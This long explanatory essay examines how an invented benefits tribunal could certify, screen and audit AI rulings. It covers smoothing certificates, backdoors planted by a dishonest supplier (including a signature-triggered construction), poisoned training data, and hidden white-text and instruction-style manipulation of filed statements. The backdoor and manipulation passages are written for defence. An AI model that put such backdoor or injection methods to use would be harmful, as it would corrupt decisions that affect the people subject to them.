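Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number z for which a normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus z standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

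Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The observed share is 0.99, so with 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so R is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. No change smaller than 1.15 can alter the vote. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of size 1.0 could alter 100 pixels by 25 each on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

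The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the count. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and altering the image moves the whole cloud. All that the operator knows is that at least 98.9% of the original cloud gets the winning answer. In the worst case, the classifier gives a different answer to exactly the 1.1% of the cloud that lies furthest in the direction of the attack. After a change of size d, the winning answer's share is then

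Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.5 could reduce the share from 98.9% to 90%, and a change of 1.0 could reduce it to 61%. At 1.15 it reaches one half, where the certificate ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the count alone, because this worst classifier might be the real one.

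The number of copies needed rises steeply with the radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius would be only 1.91 even if all 100,000 copies agreed. A radius of 2.0 would take about 218,000 copies, all agreeing, and 2.5 would take 24 million. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 49% of test images with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics card.

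Because the procedure relies on a random sample, it can issue a false certificate. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of this is at most 0.1% for each input. If the invented tribunal certified all 40,000 appeals a year this way, it could expect up to 40 false certificates. A stricter confidence level would lower that number, and Cohen and colleagues found that changing the confidence level barely affected certified accuracy.

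### Certificates for text

Normally distributed noise can't be added to a word like "forgot", but smoothing also works with other kinds of noise, as *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains in a general account of the method. For text, a common choice is to mask most of the words by replacing them with a blank marker.

Suppose the tribunal's software keeps 50 randomly chosen words of a 1,000-word statement in their original positions and masks the other 950. It makes thousands of these copies, asks the classifier to decide each one, and takes the majority outcome. An adviser then replaces d words of the statement with any words she likes. If none of the 50 positions in a copy holds a replaced word, that copy is identical to the one that the original statement would have produced, so the classifier treats it the same way. The majority share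 can therefore fall by no more than the probability Δ that a copy contains at least one replaced word:

Δ = 1 − C(1000 − d, 50) / C(1000, 50).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The majority outcome cannot change if its share minus Δ is above one half.

| Words replaced | Δ | Majority share needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | More than 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.23 | More than 0.73 |
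| 10 | 0.40 | More than 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.49 | More than 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.51 | Impossible |

With more than 13 replacements, more than half the copies contain a replaced word, so this bound can't certify the outcome even if every copy agrees. The tribunal also has to allow for chance when it estimates the share of copies that agree. If 8,000 of 10,000 copies agree, the share is at least about 0.787 with 99.9% confidence, which is enough to certify the outcome against six replacements. If 800 of 1,000 copies agree, the allowance for chance is larger, and the tribunal can certify the outcome against only five.

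The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a single replaced word is enough to reverse the outcome for any copy. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to models that rank documents, explains that real attacks usually do worse than the bound assumes because they often need several replaced words to work together, and random masking is unlikely to leave all of them visible. A proof can't rely on that, though, because some attack might need only one word.

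Masking more words strengthens the certificate but gives the classifier less text to work with. The basic bound can cover at most six replacements when 100 words are kept and 33 when 20 are kept, but in the second case the classifier has to decide an appeal from 20 scattered words. *MaskPure* (2024) gives figures for a masking method called RanMASK on AG News, a collection of short news items that the model sorts by topic. The last column shows the largest number of words that can be replaced with more than half of the texts still certain to keep their correct label.

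| Words masked | Ordinary accuracy | Replacements covered for most texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

Covering five replacements could reduce accuracy by more on appeals than the five points lost on news items. The topic of a news item is unusually easy to guess from fragments, since a few surviving words such as "striker" and "penalty" are enough. An appeal may depend on the word "never", which would appear in only one in 20 of the tribunal's copies. The loss varies even on simpler tasks. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) compared RanMASK with other defences and found that RanMASK reduced accuracy more than the others. The tribunal would have to measure the loss on its own appeals.

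Masking with fixed positions also doesn't cover insertions, because one extra word near the start moves every later word along by one. Random deletion solves this by removing words and closing the gaps. If the software deletes each word with a probability of 0.95, about 50 words of a 1,000-word statement remain. If an adviser inserts d words, the software deletes all of them with a probability of 0.95^d, and the remaining text is then just like a randomly shortened copy of the original. So if the majority outcome had a share p before the insertion, it has a share of at least 0.95^d × p afterwards. With an initial share of 0.9, the outcome is safe against 11 inserted words, because 0.95^11 × 0.9 is about 0.51. A twelfth word would bring the guaranteed share below one half. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops a version of this method with an adaptive deletion rate.

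Masking and deletion cover any words an attacker might choose, but only if the attacker changes just a few. A synonym certificate covers only substitutes from an agreed list, but it can cover a change to every word at once, as in the calculation with the toy model.

### What a certificate would cost the tribunal

Certifying 40,000 appeals a year with 10,000 copies each takes 400 million runs of the model. A small classifier that handled 1,000 copies a second would finish in under five days. If the tribunal used a language model and paid a tenth of a penny per run, the bill would be £400,000 a year.

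The tribunal could avoid most of those runs by using fewer copies to decide an appeal than to certify the ruling. Cohen and colleagues' classifier needed only 100 noisy copies to make a prediction, which took 0.15 seconds per image instead of 110. With 100 copies it abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000, because a close vote among 100 copies doesn't reliably show which answer is ahead. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could force the system to abstain by pushing the vote close to even. If the tribunal used 100 copies for every appeal and 10,000 for a random sample of 1,000 appeals, it would need 14 million runs. It would then know roughly what share of its rulings it could certify, but most appellants would have no certificate for their own case.

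### What researchers have certified in language models

Someone who can only run a language model and observe its answers cannot feasibly prove something about every possible text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, they may have to try every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs with a structure that a verifier can exploit. The tribunal's form with 20 yes-or-no questions would be a very simple example.

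Looking inside the model helps, but so far the proofs cover only parts of it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on the behaviour of single attention layers in GPT-2, the parts that determine which earlier words affect the next step. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the main experiments use five text samples. A litigant can't tell from a bound on one layer whether the model's final answer could change. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one GPT-2 mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short program, then proves several properties of that mechanism over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this doesn't verify the original GPT-2.

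Current verifiers usually compute conservative bounds rather than exact ones so they can handle large networks, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), and a bound that is slightly loose in one layer becomes looser in the next. Engineers could instead build a model whose output can never change sharply. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would damage the model, because many tasks require attention to switch abruptly from one word to another.

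Smoothing is more promising for a ruling because it needs no access to the model's inner workings. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, whose answers can even be random. The masking argument has the same advantage, so the tribunal could apply it to a commercial language model that reasons at length, as long as the result is "uphold" or "set aside". The model would probably need extra training on masked statements, just as Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images.

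The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that the usual tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input are impractical for large models that read both images and text. It studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer copies, but it certifies robustness only to changes in the image. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) criticises earlier methods for running the model too many times and proposes a more efficient form of smoothing for large language models.

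A certificate for the outcome does not cover the written reasons, which are much harder to certify. A model writes one token at a time, and changing an early token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. A different word may also be no worse than the original. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) cites both difficulties as reasons not to simply treat each word as a classification. It instead certifies that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

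That paper deals with poisoned training data, the threat from insiders and vendors in the tribunal's threat model. It builds on a method that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose the tribunal assigned its past appeals to 100 parts by case number. An insider who relabels one appeal affects only the model trained on that appeal, and so changes at most one vote. If 80 models vote to uphold a demand and 20 vote to set it aside, relabelling any 29 appeals cannot change the outcome, because the majority would still be at least 51 to 49. However, each model learns from only 1% of the tribunal's past appeals.

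## What such a proof leaves open in a legal case

Suppose the invented tribunal pays for all the computing and attaches a certificate to every ruling it can certify. Even if every proof is correct, the losing party could still have good reason to doubt a ruling.

### Thirteen words out of a thousand

When 50 words of a 1,000-word statement are left visible, the masking certificate covers at most 13 replaced words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 10^90 versions differ from the filed statement in exactly 13 places. But an appellant who replaces every word of a 14-word sentence exceeds the limit.

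The limit matters because the appellant writes the whole statement. In image research, the attacker usually starts from an existing photograph, so a change can be measured against it. An appeal may have no honest original to compare with. If an adviser drafts all 1,000 words with the tribunal's model in mind, the client's own version might have differed in hundreds of places. A certificate covering changes to 13 words doesn't show how the model would have decided that version.

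A large manipulation can even make a certificate easier to get. Suppose an appellant adds the word "hospital" 100 times in white text, and the toy word-counting model decides each masked copy. More than 99% of the copies will contain "hospital" at least once, so the model will set the demand aside in nearly all of them. The certificate will be about as strong as the method allows. It will correctly prove that replacing a dozen words would not change the result, because at least 88 of the hidden words would remain.

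Long texts seem to tolerate word substitutions better than short ones. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) tested BERT, an early language model. On SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs, only 6.42% of the texts could withstand any four substitutions. On long film reviews, 61.52% could withstand any three.

Researchers have also widened the set of permitted changes. *CERT-ED* (2024) covers added and deleted words as well as replaced ones. *AdaptDel* covers over 50% more edits on average, mainly by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. But it acknowledges that counting edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for whether the meaning has changed.

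A synonym certificate comes closer to covering changes that preserve meaning. *SAFER* (2020) lets an attacker replace each word with any of its synonyms in a table, and assumes that human readers would find that every resulting text means the same. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) starts from lists of similar words and uses a language model to reject substitutions that make the text much less probable. This removes nonsense, but "I told the office in March" is about as probable as "I told the office in May", and a deadline may fall between them. The tribunal's judges would have to approve the table themselves. Even then, the certificate wouldn't cover a new paragraph or a story told in a different order.

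### A stable outcome can be wrong

A certificate shows that the system's outcome stays the same across the listed rewordings, but not that the outcome is legally correct. In the toy model, an appeal about the new benefit loses by default if the statement contains none of the words that the model gives weight to. If none of the listed synonyms has any weight either, the tribunal can certify "uphold". The appellant then loses under rules that don't apply to her, and the certificate proves only that no rewording from the list would have helped.

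Measuring certified accuracy would reveal such errors, but for a new benefit the tribunal can't do this until judges have decided enough appeals themselves.

### When one word should decide the case

Sometimes a system should change its decision when a single word changes. Suppose an appeal depends on the sentence "I never received the letter", and the tribunal has a certificate that replacing any one word won't change the system's decision. The system must then give the same outcome for "I duly received the letter". If the law requires different outcomes, the certificate proves that the system gets one of them wrong. Changing a date can matter as much if there is a time limit, and so can changing a name if the question is who made the mistake.

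*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proved that, for some texts and models, replacing any single word with any other word, not only a synonym, would leave the classification unchanged. This is reassuring if the task is to judge whether a film review is favourable, but it would be alarming in an appeal that depends on the word "never", because replacing that word should be able to change the decision.

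The tribunal's masking method makes the problem hard to avoid, because each word is visible in only 5% of the copies. If 80% of the copies vote to uphold the demand, no single word could have changed the result in the appellant's favour.

Researchers call a model over-sensitive if it reacts to changes that should not matter, and over-invariant if it ignores changes that should. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks have both faults. The researchers could alter the content that defined almost any image's category without changing the network's internal activity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training networks to resist small changes makes over-invariance worse.

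The clearest demonstration is in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%. The certificate covered changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within that limit so that people would see a different number. Their software found a similar image of another digit, lined it up with the original and changed the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of altered and unaltered digits.

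The classifier kept the original label on 96% of 100 digits altered by the software, but it agreed with the human labels on 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

An ordinary model without any defence agreed with people on 51% of the images where the software's changes had altered the label people gave. Five models with defences agreed on only 8% to 27%, although some of them were designed for smaller or different changes. The images were simple and the changes were large, so these percentages don't indicate how well an AI system would decide legal disputes.

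An ideal measure of distance would solve the problem by always placing a file closer to files with the same right outcome than to files with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the original task. With such a measure, a clerk at the tribunal could take one appeal that should succeed and one that should fail, and decide every new appeal correctly by giving it the outcome of the nearer one.

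The trade-off is acute in law because changing one word can change the correct ruling. A system that correctly handles an appeal that depends on one word can't be certified against arbitrary one-word replacements. If the tribunal set its supplier a target for the share of rulings with certificates, it would reward the supplier for a system that ignores decisive words.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Luz de Araujo, 2024) describes the danger that developers will improve a measure of a desirable property at the expense of the property itself or of the system's main task. Of the 74 research papers it reviews, 62 tried to improve such a measure, but only 48 studied the effect on other measures.

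The tribunal could instead certify stability only for changes that its judges consider harmless, and test separately whether decisive changes alter the outcome. It could also keep negations, dates, names and sums of money visible in every masked copy. The certificate would then cover only replacements that neither remove nor add such terms. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a training method that makes language models more resistant to both faults, which it calls "fickleness" and "obstinacy".

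### What the tribunal can check on each new appeal

If the tribunal can certify 600 of 1,000 past appeals, it can expect to certify about 57% to 63% of similar future appeals. The rate could fall if the law changes or advisers start writing differently. An appellant also can't tell from the rate whether her own ruling has a certificate.

Software can certify a ruling without knowing the right outcome, so the tribunal can run the procedure on each new statement. *AdaptDel* used 1,000 copies of each text to reach a decision and 4,000 to certify it, half the number in the earlier estimate. For each appeal, the software can report how many changed words the certificate covers and at what confidence, and confirm that the model and its settings match those the proof assumes. It can't determine whether the outcome is right or whether the appellant made a larger change than the certificate covers.

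Certificates that take less computation may not give a guarantee for each individual appeal. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy certificates" with marginal guarantees, which hold on average across inputs. If such a guarantee held for 99% of 24,000 certificates, about 240 would be false, and they might all concern the same type of appeal. Smoothing's rare false certificates come from the random choice of copies, which an appellant can't influence. With a marginal guarantee, the errors also depend on which statements are submitted, which appellants can influence through what they write.

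### A supplier who keeps a key

The vendor in the tribunal's threat model could plant a weakness and keep it secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that buys a model to assess loan applications. The supplier then sells applicants instructions for altering a few details, such as the last digits of the sum requested, so that the model approves them. A dishonest vendor could sell the same kind of instructions to the tribunal's appellants.

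Formally, a backdoor comes with a secret key that lets its holder take any input x and calculate a similar input x′ for which the model gives the opposite outcome. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

One construction uses digital signatures to put a backdoor in any classifier. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The supplier makes the model treat one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision. Ordinary inputs have practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so tests that only run the model won't reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does,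 that some functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Someone who inspected the model's weights might notice the signature check, but couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor without the secret key.

The other construction hides a backdoor even from someone who can inspect all the weights and training data, but it works only for much simpler models, namely networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen weights in the first layer. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks receive.

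*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an outsider without the key could attack one of the 2022 models at least as effectively as someone who has it. It also presents a backdoor that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

A valid certificate still holds. If the tribunal itself proves that no permitted change alters an outcome, then no backdoor that needs only those changes can alter it either. But that proof is hard to get. Suppose a fast verifier could certify many of an honest model's rulings against changes large enough to trigger the backdoor. It couldn't certify any of the backdoored model's rulings, because each has a trigger nearby, and this difference would expose the backdoor. So if a backdoor is undetectable, no fast verifier can certify many of the honest model's rulings against changes that large.

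Smoothing avoids this obstacle because its certificate applies to the vote, not to the supplier's original model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar averaging can neutralise backdoors triggered by small changes to the input. But a supplier who knows how much noise the operator adds can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

A supplier can also make the vote consistently wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose supplier keeps a secret list of people whose returns the model always passes. If the model is wrong about every version of someone's return, averaging over similar versions won't correct it. With the tribunal's masking, a name that appears once would be visible in too few copies to control a clear vote, so the supplier would need a signal that runs through the whole statement, such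 as a writing style.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper's main result is more hopeful, showing that under some conditions an operator can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. The idea comes from a way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the operator picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

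For a model that predicts numbers, the operator can choose two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the real one. The operator runs the model on both, extends the line through the two predictions to estimate the output for the real input, then repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates. The supplier can't prepare for these queries because they look like ordinary random inputs.

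Such a proof works only if the right answers follow a simple pattern, such as a straight line, and the inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Other versions allow polynomials or shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that such a pattern links the wording of statements to the right outcomes of appeals. The rule for deciding appeals from a form with 20 yes-or-no questions might be simple enough, but then the tribunal could probably write it themselves and wouldn't need the supplier's model.

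The tribunal could also choose the random numbers and require the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take much more computing than the training. They also help little if the tribunal relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

A backdoor planted only through mislabelled training cases is easier to deal with. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method can't give the attacker a cryptographic advantage. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, someone with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. So an insider who can only relabel past appeals has less power than a vendor who controls the training.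 However, to learn to recognise the trigger, the tribunal would need full access to the model and enough examples, and it might not get those examples until people had already used the trigger.

### Whether adversarial inputs are unavoidable

Some theorems suggest that no supplier, however honest, could build a fully robust system. The best-known are in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes them as showing that, as inputs gain dimensions, the probability that a given input is either misclassified or close to one with a different classification approaches 1. Related results show that if a model misclassifies some inputs, most inputs are close to a misclassified one.

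Even a very accurate system has errors close to most inputs when the inputs are long, because a longer input can be changed in more ways that lead to an error. Suppose a form has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, every combination of answers is equally likely, and the system is wrong about 3% of the combinations. However those errors are arranged, changing about 30 answers or fewer, 3% of the form, is enough to turn at least half of all possible completed forms into ones the system gets wrong. With 100,000 questions and the same error rate, the number is about 300, or only 0.3% of the form.

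The weak point is the assumption that every combination of answers is equally likely. The theorems still hold if there is some variation, but not if the data is packed too tightly into a small part of the space of possible inputs. Real answers depend on one another, so someone who says she never received a letter won't also say she replied to it. Most possible word sequences are gibberish, and real statements take up a tiny part of that space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, the data must be concentrated in this way.

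Human performance suggests that robust classifiers do exist for some tasks. In the digit experiment, everyone who labelled the 100 unaltered images agreed on 98 of them. A judge also wouldn't change a ruling because of a missing bracket, which was enough to change Legal-BERT's output. If people can handle these inputs reliably, the theorems' assumptions probably don't hold for these inputs.

This argument is weaker for legal persuasion. The two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment often disagreed about which argument was more persuasive. Nobody can test thousands of versions of a statement on the same judge to look for a weakness, either. Human performance therefore gives more reason to expect robustness to typing errors and layout changes than to skilful rewording.

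Researchers have tried to measure the limit on real data. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains that the spread of the data limits how robust any model for a given problem can be. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that this effect alone doesn't explain why existing classifiers are so vulnerable, and concluded that the theorems are no reason to give up on more robust ones. The theorems give the tribunal a reason not to demand immunity from every small change, but they don't prevent it from certifying a limited list of harmless changes.

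### What a certificate guarantees

The table assumes that the tribunal computed the certificate correctly for the system it uses.

| Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| --- | --- |
| No permitted change to the filed statement alters the outcome, however skilled the attacker | The outcome would survive a larger rewrite or a kind of change outside the permitted set |
| If a manipulation made only permitted changes to an honest draft, it did not affect the result | The filed statement contains no manipulation |
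| The system gives the same outcome to every permitted version | That outcome is legally right, or would change if a decisive word did |
| The proof applies to this statement, at the stated confidence if the method uses random copies | The next statement will get a certificate, or the past rate of certificates will continue |
| No backdoor that needs only permitted changes can alter this outcome | The supplier is honest, or the model has no backdoor that needs larger changes |

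## Screening inputs and sending cases to a person

Since a certificate leaves many questions unanswered, the tribunal could accept that its model has weaknesses and design a procedure that accounts for them. Software would clean each document before the model reads it and flag suspicious ones. The system would send doubtful cases to a person.

### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argued that most organisations should handle attacks this way. A robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing to train as a standard one, and it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

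They compare the two kinds of model with a short calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all errors are equally harmful, the ordinary model's error rate is

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p,

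and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when z = pA. For the invented tribunal, with 97% accuracy and 1% of statements manipulated, z is 0.97 of a percentage point. A robust model that was less than about 96% accurate would do more harm than good. Masking 90% of the words cost five points even on news items, so it would fail this test.

The answer changes if a manipulated outcome is worse than an ordinary mistake. Raff and his co-authors point out that someone who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, whereas a fraudster may move the money abroad. If a manipulated outcome is k times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss becomes kpA / (1 − p + kp). With k = 10, the tribunal could accept a loss of 8.9 points, and masking might be worthwhile.

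The break-even loss also depends on how often attacks succeed. If a share s of them would beat the ordinary model, the break-even loss with equal harms is psA. Subramanian's fixed note reversed only 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts. At that rate, a robust model could give up only 0.004 of a point. The tribunal therefore can't use the formula until it estimates how many people will attack, how often they will succeed and how much harm they will do.

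In the version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues use their own judgment to rate types of attack by how realistic they are for an average company. They consider it realistic for someone with limited knowledge of a finished model to alter its input, as an appellant would. They consider poisoned training data unlikely and suggest a cheap remedy. The tribunal would digitally sign each appeal and its outcome on the day of the decision, so that later relabelling would invalidate the signature. This wouldn't stop an insider from recording the wrong outcome before it was signed.

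They also review eight incidents and published attacks to see whether measures outside the model would have helped. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition check, and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have made this fraud much harder. They found few alternatives to a robust model for an antivirus product that anyone could install and study. Outsiders had fooled it by adding harmless-looking strings to malicious files. Those strings worked much like the extra "hospital" in an appellant's statement.

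### How a court differs from most companies

Raff and colleagues still recommend work on robust models for three kinds of organisation: those where a successful attack would bring the attacker a large reward, those that supply models to others, and government bodies and their suppliers. The tribunal is a government body, and a company that sells ruling software to courts fits at least two of these kinds. A large commercial arbitration fits the first because of the money at stake.

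The tribunal meets the criterion for government bodies only formally. That criterion exists because hostile states attack governments, and those states have little interest in who repays a benefits overpayment. A better reason for caution is that some of the proposed alternatives don't suit a court.

A company can require a credit card before anyone uses its model, but a tribunal has to accept an appeal from anyone who receives a demand. A company can also retrain its model every quarter so that old attacks stop working. If a tribunal did that, its old tests and certificates would no longer apply, and two people with the same facts could get different results in March and April. If a tribunal uses a commercial language model, an adviser can rent the same model and rehearse on it.

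Auditing suits a court better. Judges could re-decide a random sample of the year's appeals without seeing the system's outcomes. If they found no manipulation in 300 appeals, the tribunal could say with 95% confidence that manipulation affected no more than about 1% of the year's appeals. This assumes the judges would recognise manipulation, which is reasonable for hidden text but much less so for careful rewording.

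### Making the model read what a person can see

Document cleaning is meant to give the model only the text that a human reader can see. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a procedure for public research grants, where the applicant also writes the document and also wants a particular answer:

1. Software calculates a fingerprint of the original file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
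2. It opens every part of the file, including comments, metadata and earlier revisions, and keeps only the visible text and the section structure.
3. It searches for phrases that look like instructions to a model, and records anything suspicious in a report.
4. It calculates a second fingerprint, for the cleaned text, and passes that text to the model.

If an appellant adds "hospital" in white text, her score in the toy model rises from −0.2 to 1.0. Cleaning removes everything that a reader can't see, so it returns the score to −0.2 without having to recognise the trick. The search for suspicious phrases is less reliable. It might miss an instruction in unusual words, and it might flag an appellant who innocently asks the tribunal to ignore her previous letter.

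It is hard to decide what counts as visible. The tribunal could turn each page into a picture and have software read the picture, which would remove white text and metadata. But the software might pick up pale grey letters that a person would miss, or fail to read a smudged "never". The model would also still read a sentence on page 37 of an attachment that nobody at the tribunal opens. Bicakci accepts that no set of rules can cover every hiding place, and he doesn't measure how much his design would catch. A court would have to test the design with adaptive attacks, even though Galileu's screening caught the white text in Parauapebas.

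Cleaning can also remove something important, such as a doctor's comment in the margin. The two fingerprints and the report let an auditor check what the software changed. Bicakci would also run the model in a protected part of the processor, which would sign a record of the model, instructions and text that produced each result. An appellant could then have someone verify that the tribunal used the approved system on her statement. He emphasises that this check doesn't show that the system made a good decision.

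Cleaning doesn't change visible wording, so an appellant's angry tone, or her choice of "overlooked" instead of "forgot", can still affect the model. Bicakci relies mainly on secrecy here, reasoning that applicants can't exploit a model whose behaviour they can't observe. He acknowledges that they could still learn something from the pattern of results. The benefits agency sees every result, so secrecy would hinder it far less than an individual appellant.

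### What a detector does to honest people

A detector looks for signs of tampering that remain after cleaning, or for statements unlike those the model has seen. It is also a classifier, so it makes two kinds of error. Suppose a detector catches 95% of tampered statements and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The table shows what would happen to the tribunal's 40,000 appeals at the three rates of tampering considered earlier.

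| Statements tampered with | Caught | Missed | Honest statements flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 38 | 2 | 799 | 5% |
| 1% | 380 | 20 | 792 | 32% |
| 5% | 1,900 | 100 | 760 | 71% |

If 1% of statements have been tampered with, about two in three flags fall on honest people, even though the detector sounds accurate. Honest statements outnumber tampered ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest statements produces more flags than a high detection rate on tampered ones.

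If the tribunal rejected every flagged statement, 792 honest people a year would lose their chance to be heard. A flag should therefore only send the appeal to a judge. At half an hour each, the 1,172 flagged appeals would take 586 hours, or a little over a third of a judge's year. That is manageable, but honest appellants whose statements are flagged would still wait longer to learn whether they owe the money.

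She may also face suspicion, because a judge who knows that software flagged her statement might take an odd phrase as a sign of dishonesty. The tribunal could reduce this risk by mixing flagged appeals with randomly chosen ones and asking the judge to decide from the cleaned text before learning which ones were flagged. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that the appellant knowingly cheated or that she owes the money.

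The average false-flag rate can also hide an unfair pattern. Suppose 4,000 honest appellants use translation software that leaves invisible characters in their statements, and the detector flags 15% of them. They would account for 600 of the 792 false flags, while the detector would flag about 0.5% of other honest appellants. An assessor should ask for the false-flag rate in each group likely to write or format its statements differently.

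If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest statements, it would produce about 40 false flags, and nine flags in ten would be correct. To show that the rate was that low, the tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 honest statements without a single flag.

The catch rate is harder to establish because it depends on which tricks the test includes. Attackers can also revise a statement if they learn that the detector flagged it. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of 45 versions got through. The tribunal therefore shouldn't let people upload drafts and see at once whether they pass.

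### Letting the system decline to decide

Under abstention, the system declines to decide and passes the case to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the model's probability is close to one half. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing how close. The tribunal could apply it as follows:

1. Take 999 past appeals that the model didn't train on and whose right outcomes are known.
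2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right outcome. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Put the scores in order and take the 990th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new appeal, keep every outcome whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30.

The system decides an appeal if only one outcome remains and sends it to a judge if both do, which would happen if the appeal's probability of success was between 0.30 and 0.70.

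This procedure guarantees that the right outcome will be among those kept at least 99% of the time, a property called coverage. If the new appeal resembles the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the procedure keeps the right outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model leaves both outcomes in place more often.

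At the tribunal, 99% coverage means that the system excludes the right outcome in at most about 400 appeals a year. Without abstention, it would make 1,200 errors. Suppose 2,000 appeals fall in the uncertain range, and the model would have got 800 of them wrong. Judges decide those 2,000 instead, which leaves 400 wrong outcomes among the 38,000 appeals that the system decides alone. The model is confident in those 400, so nothing in its output shows that they are wrong.

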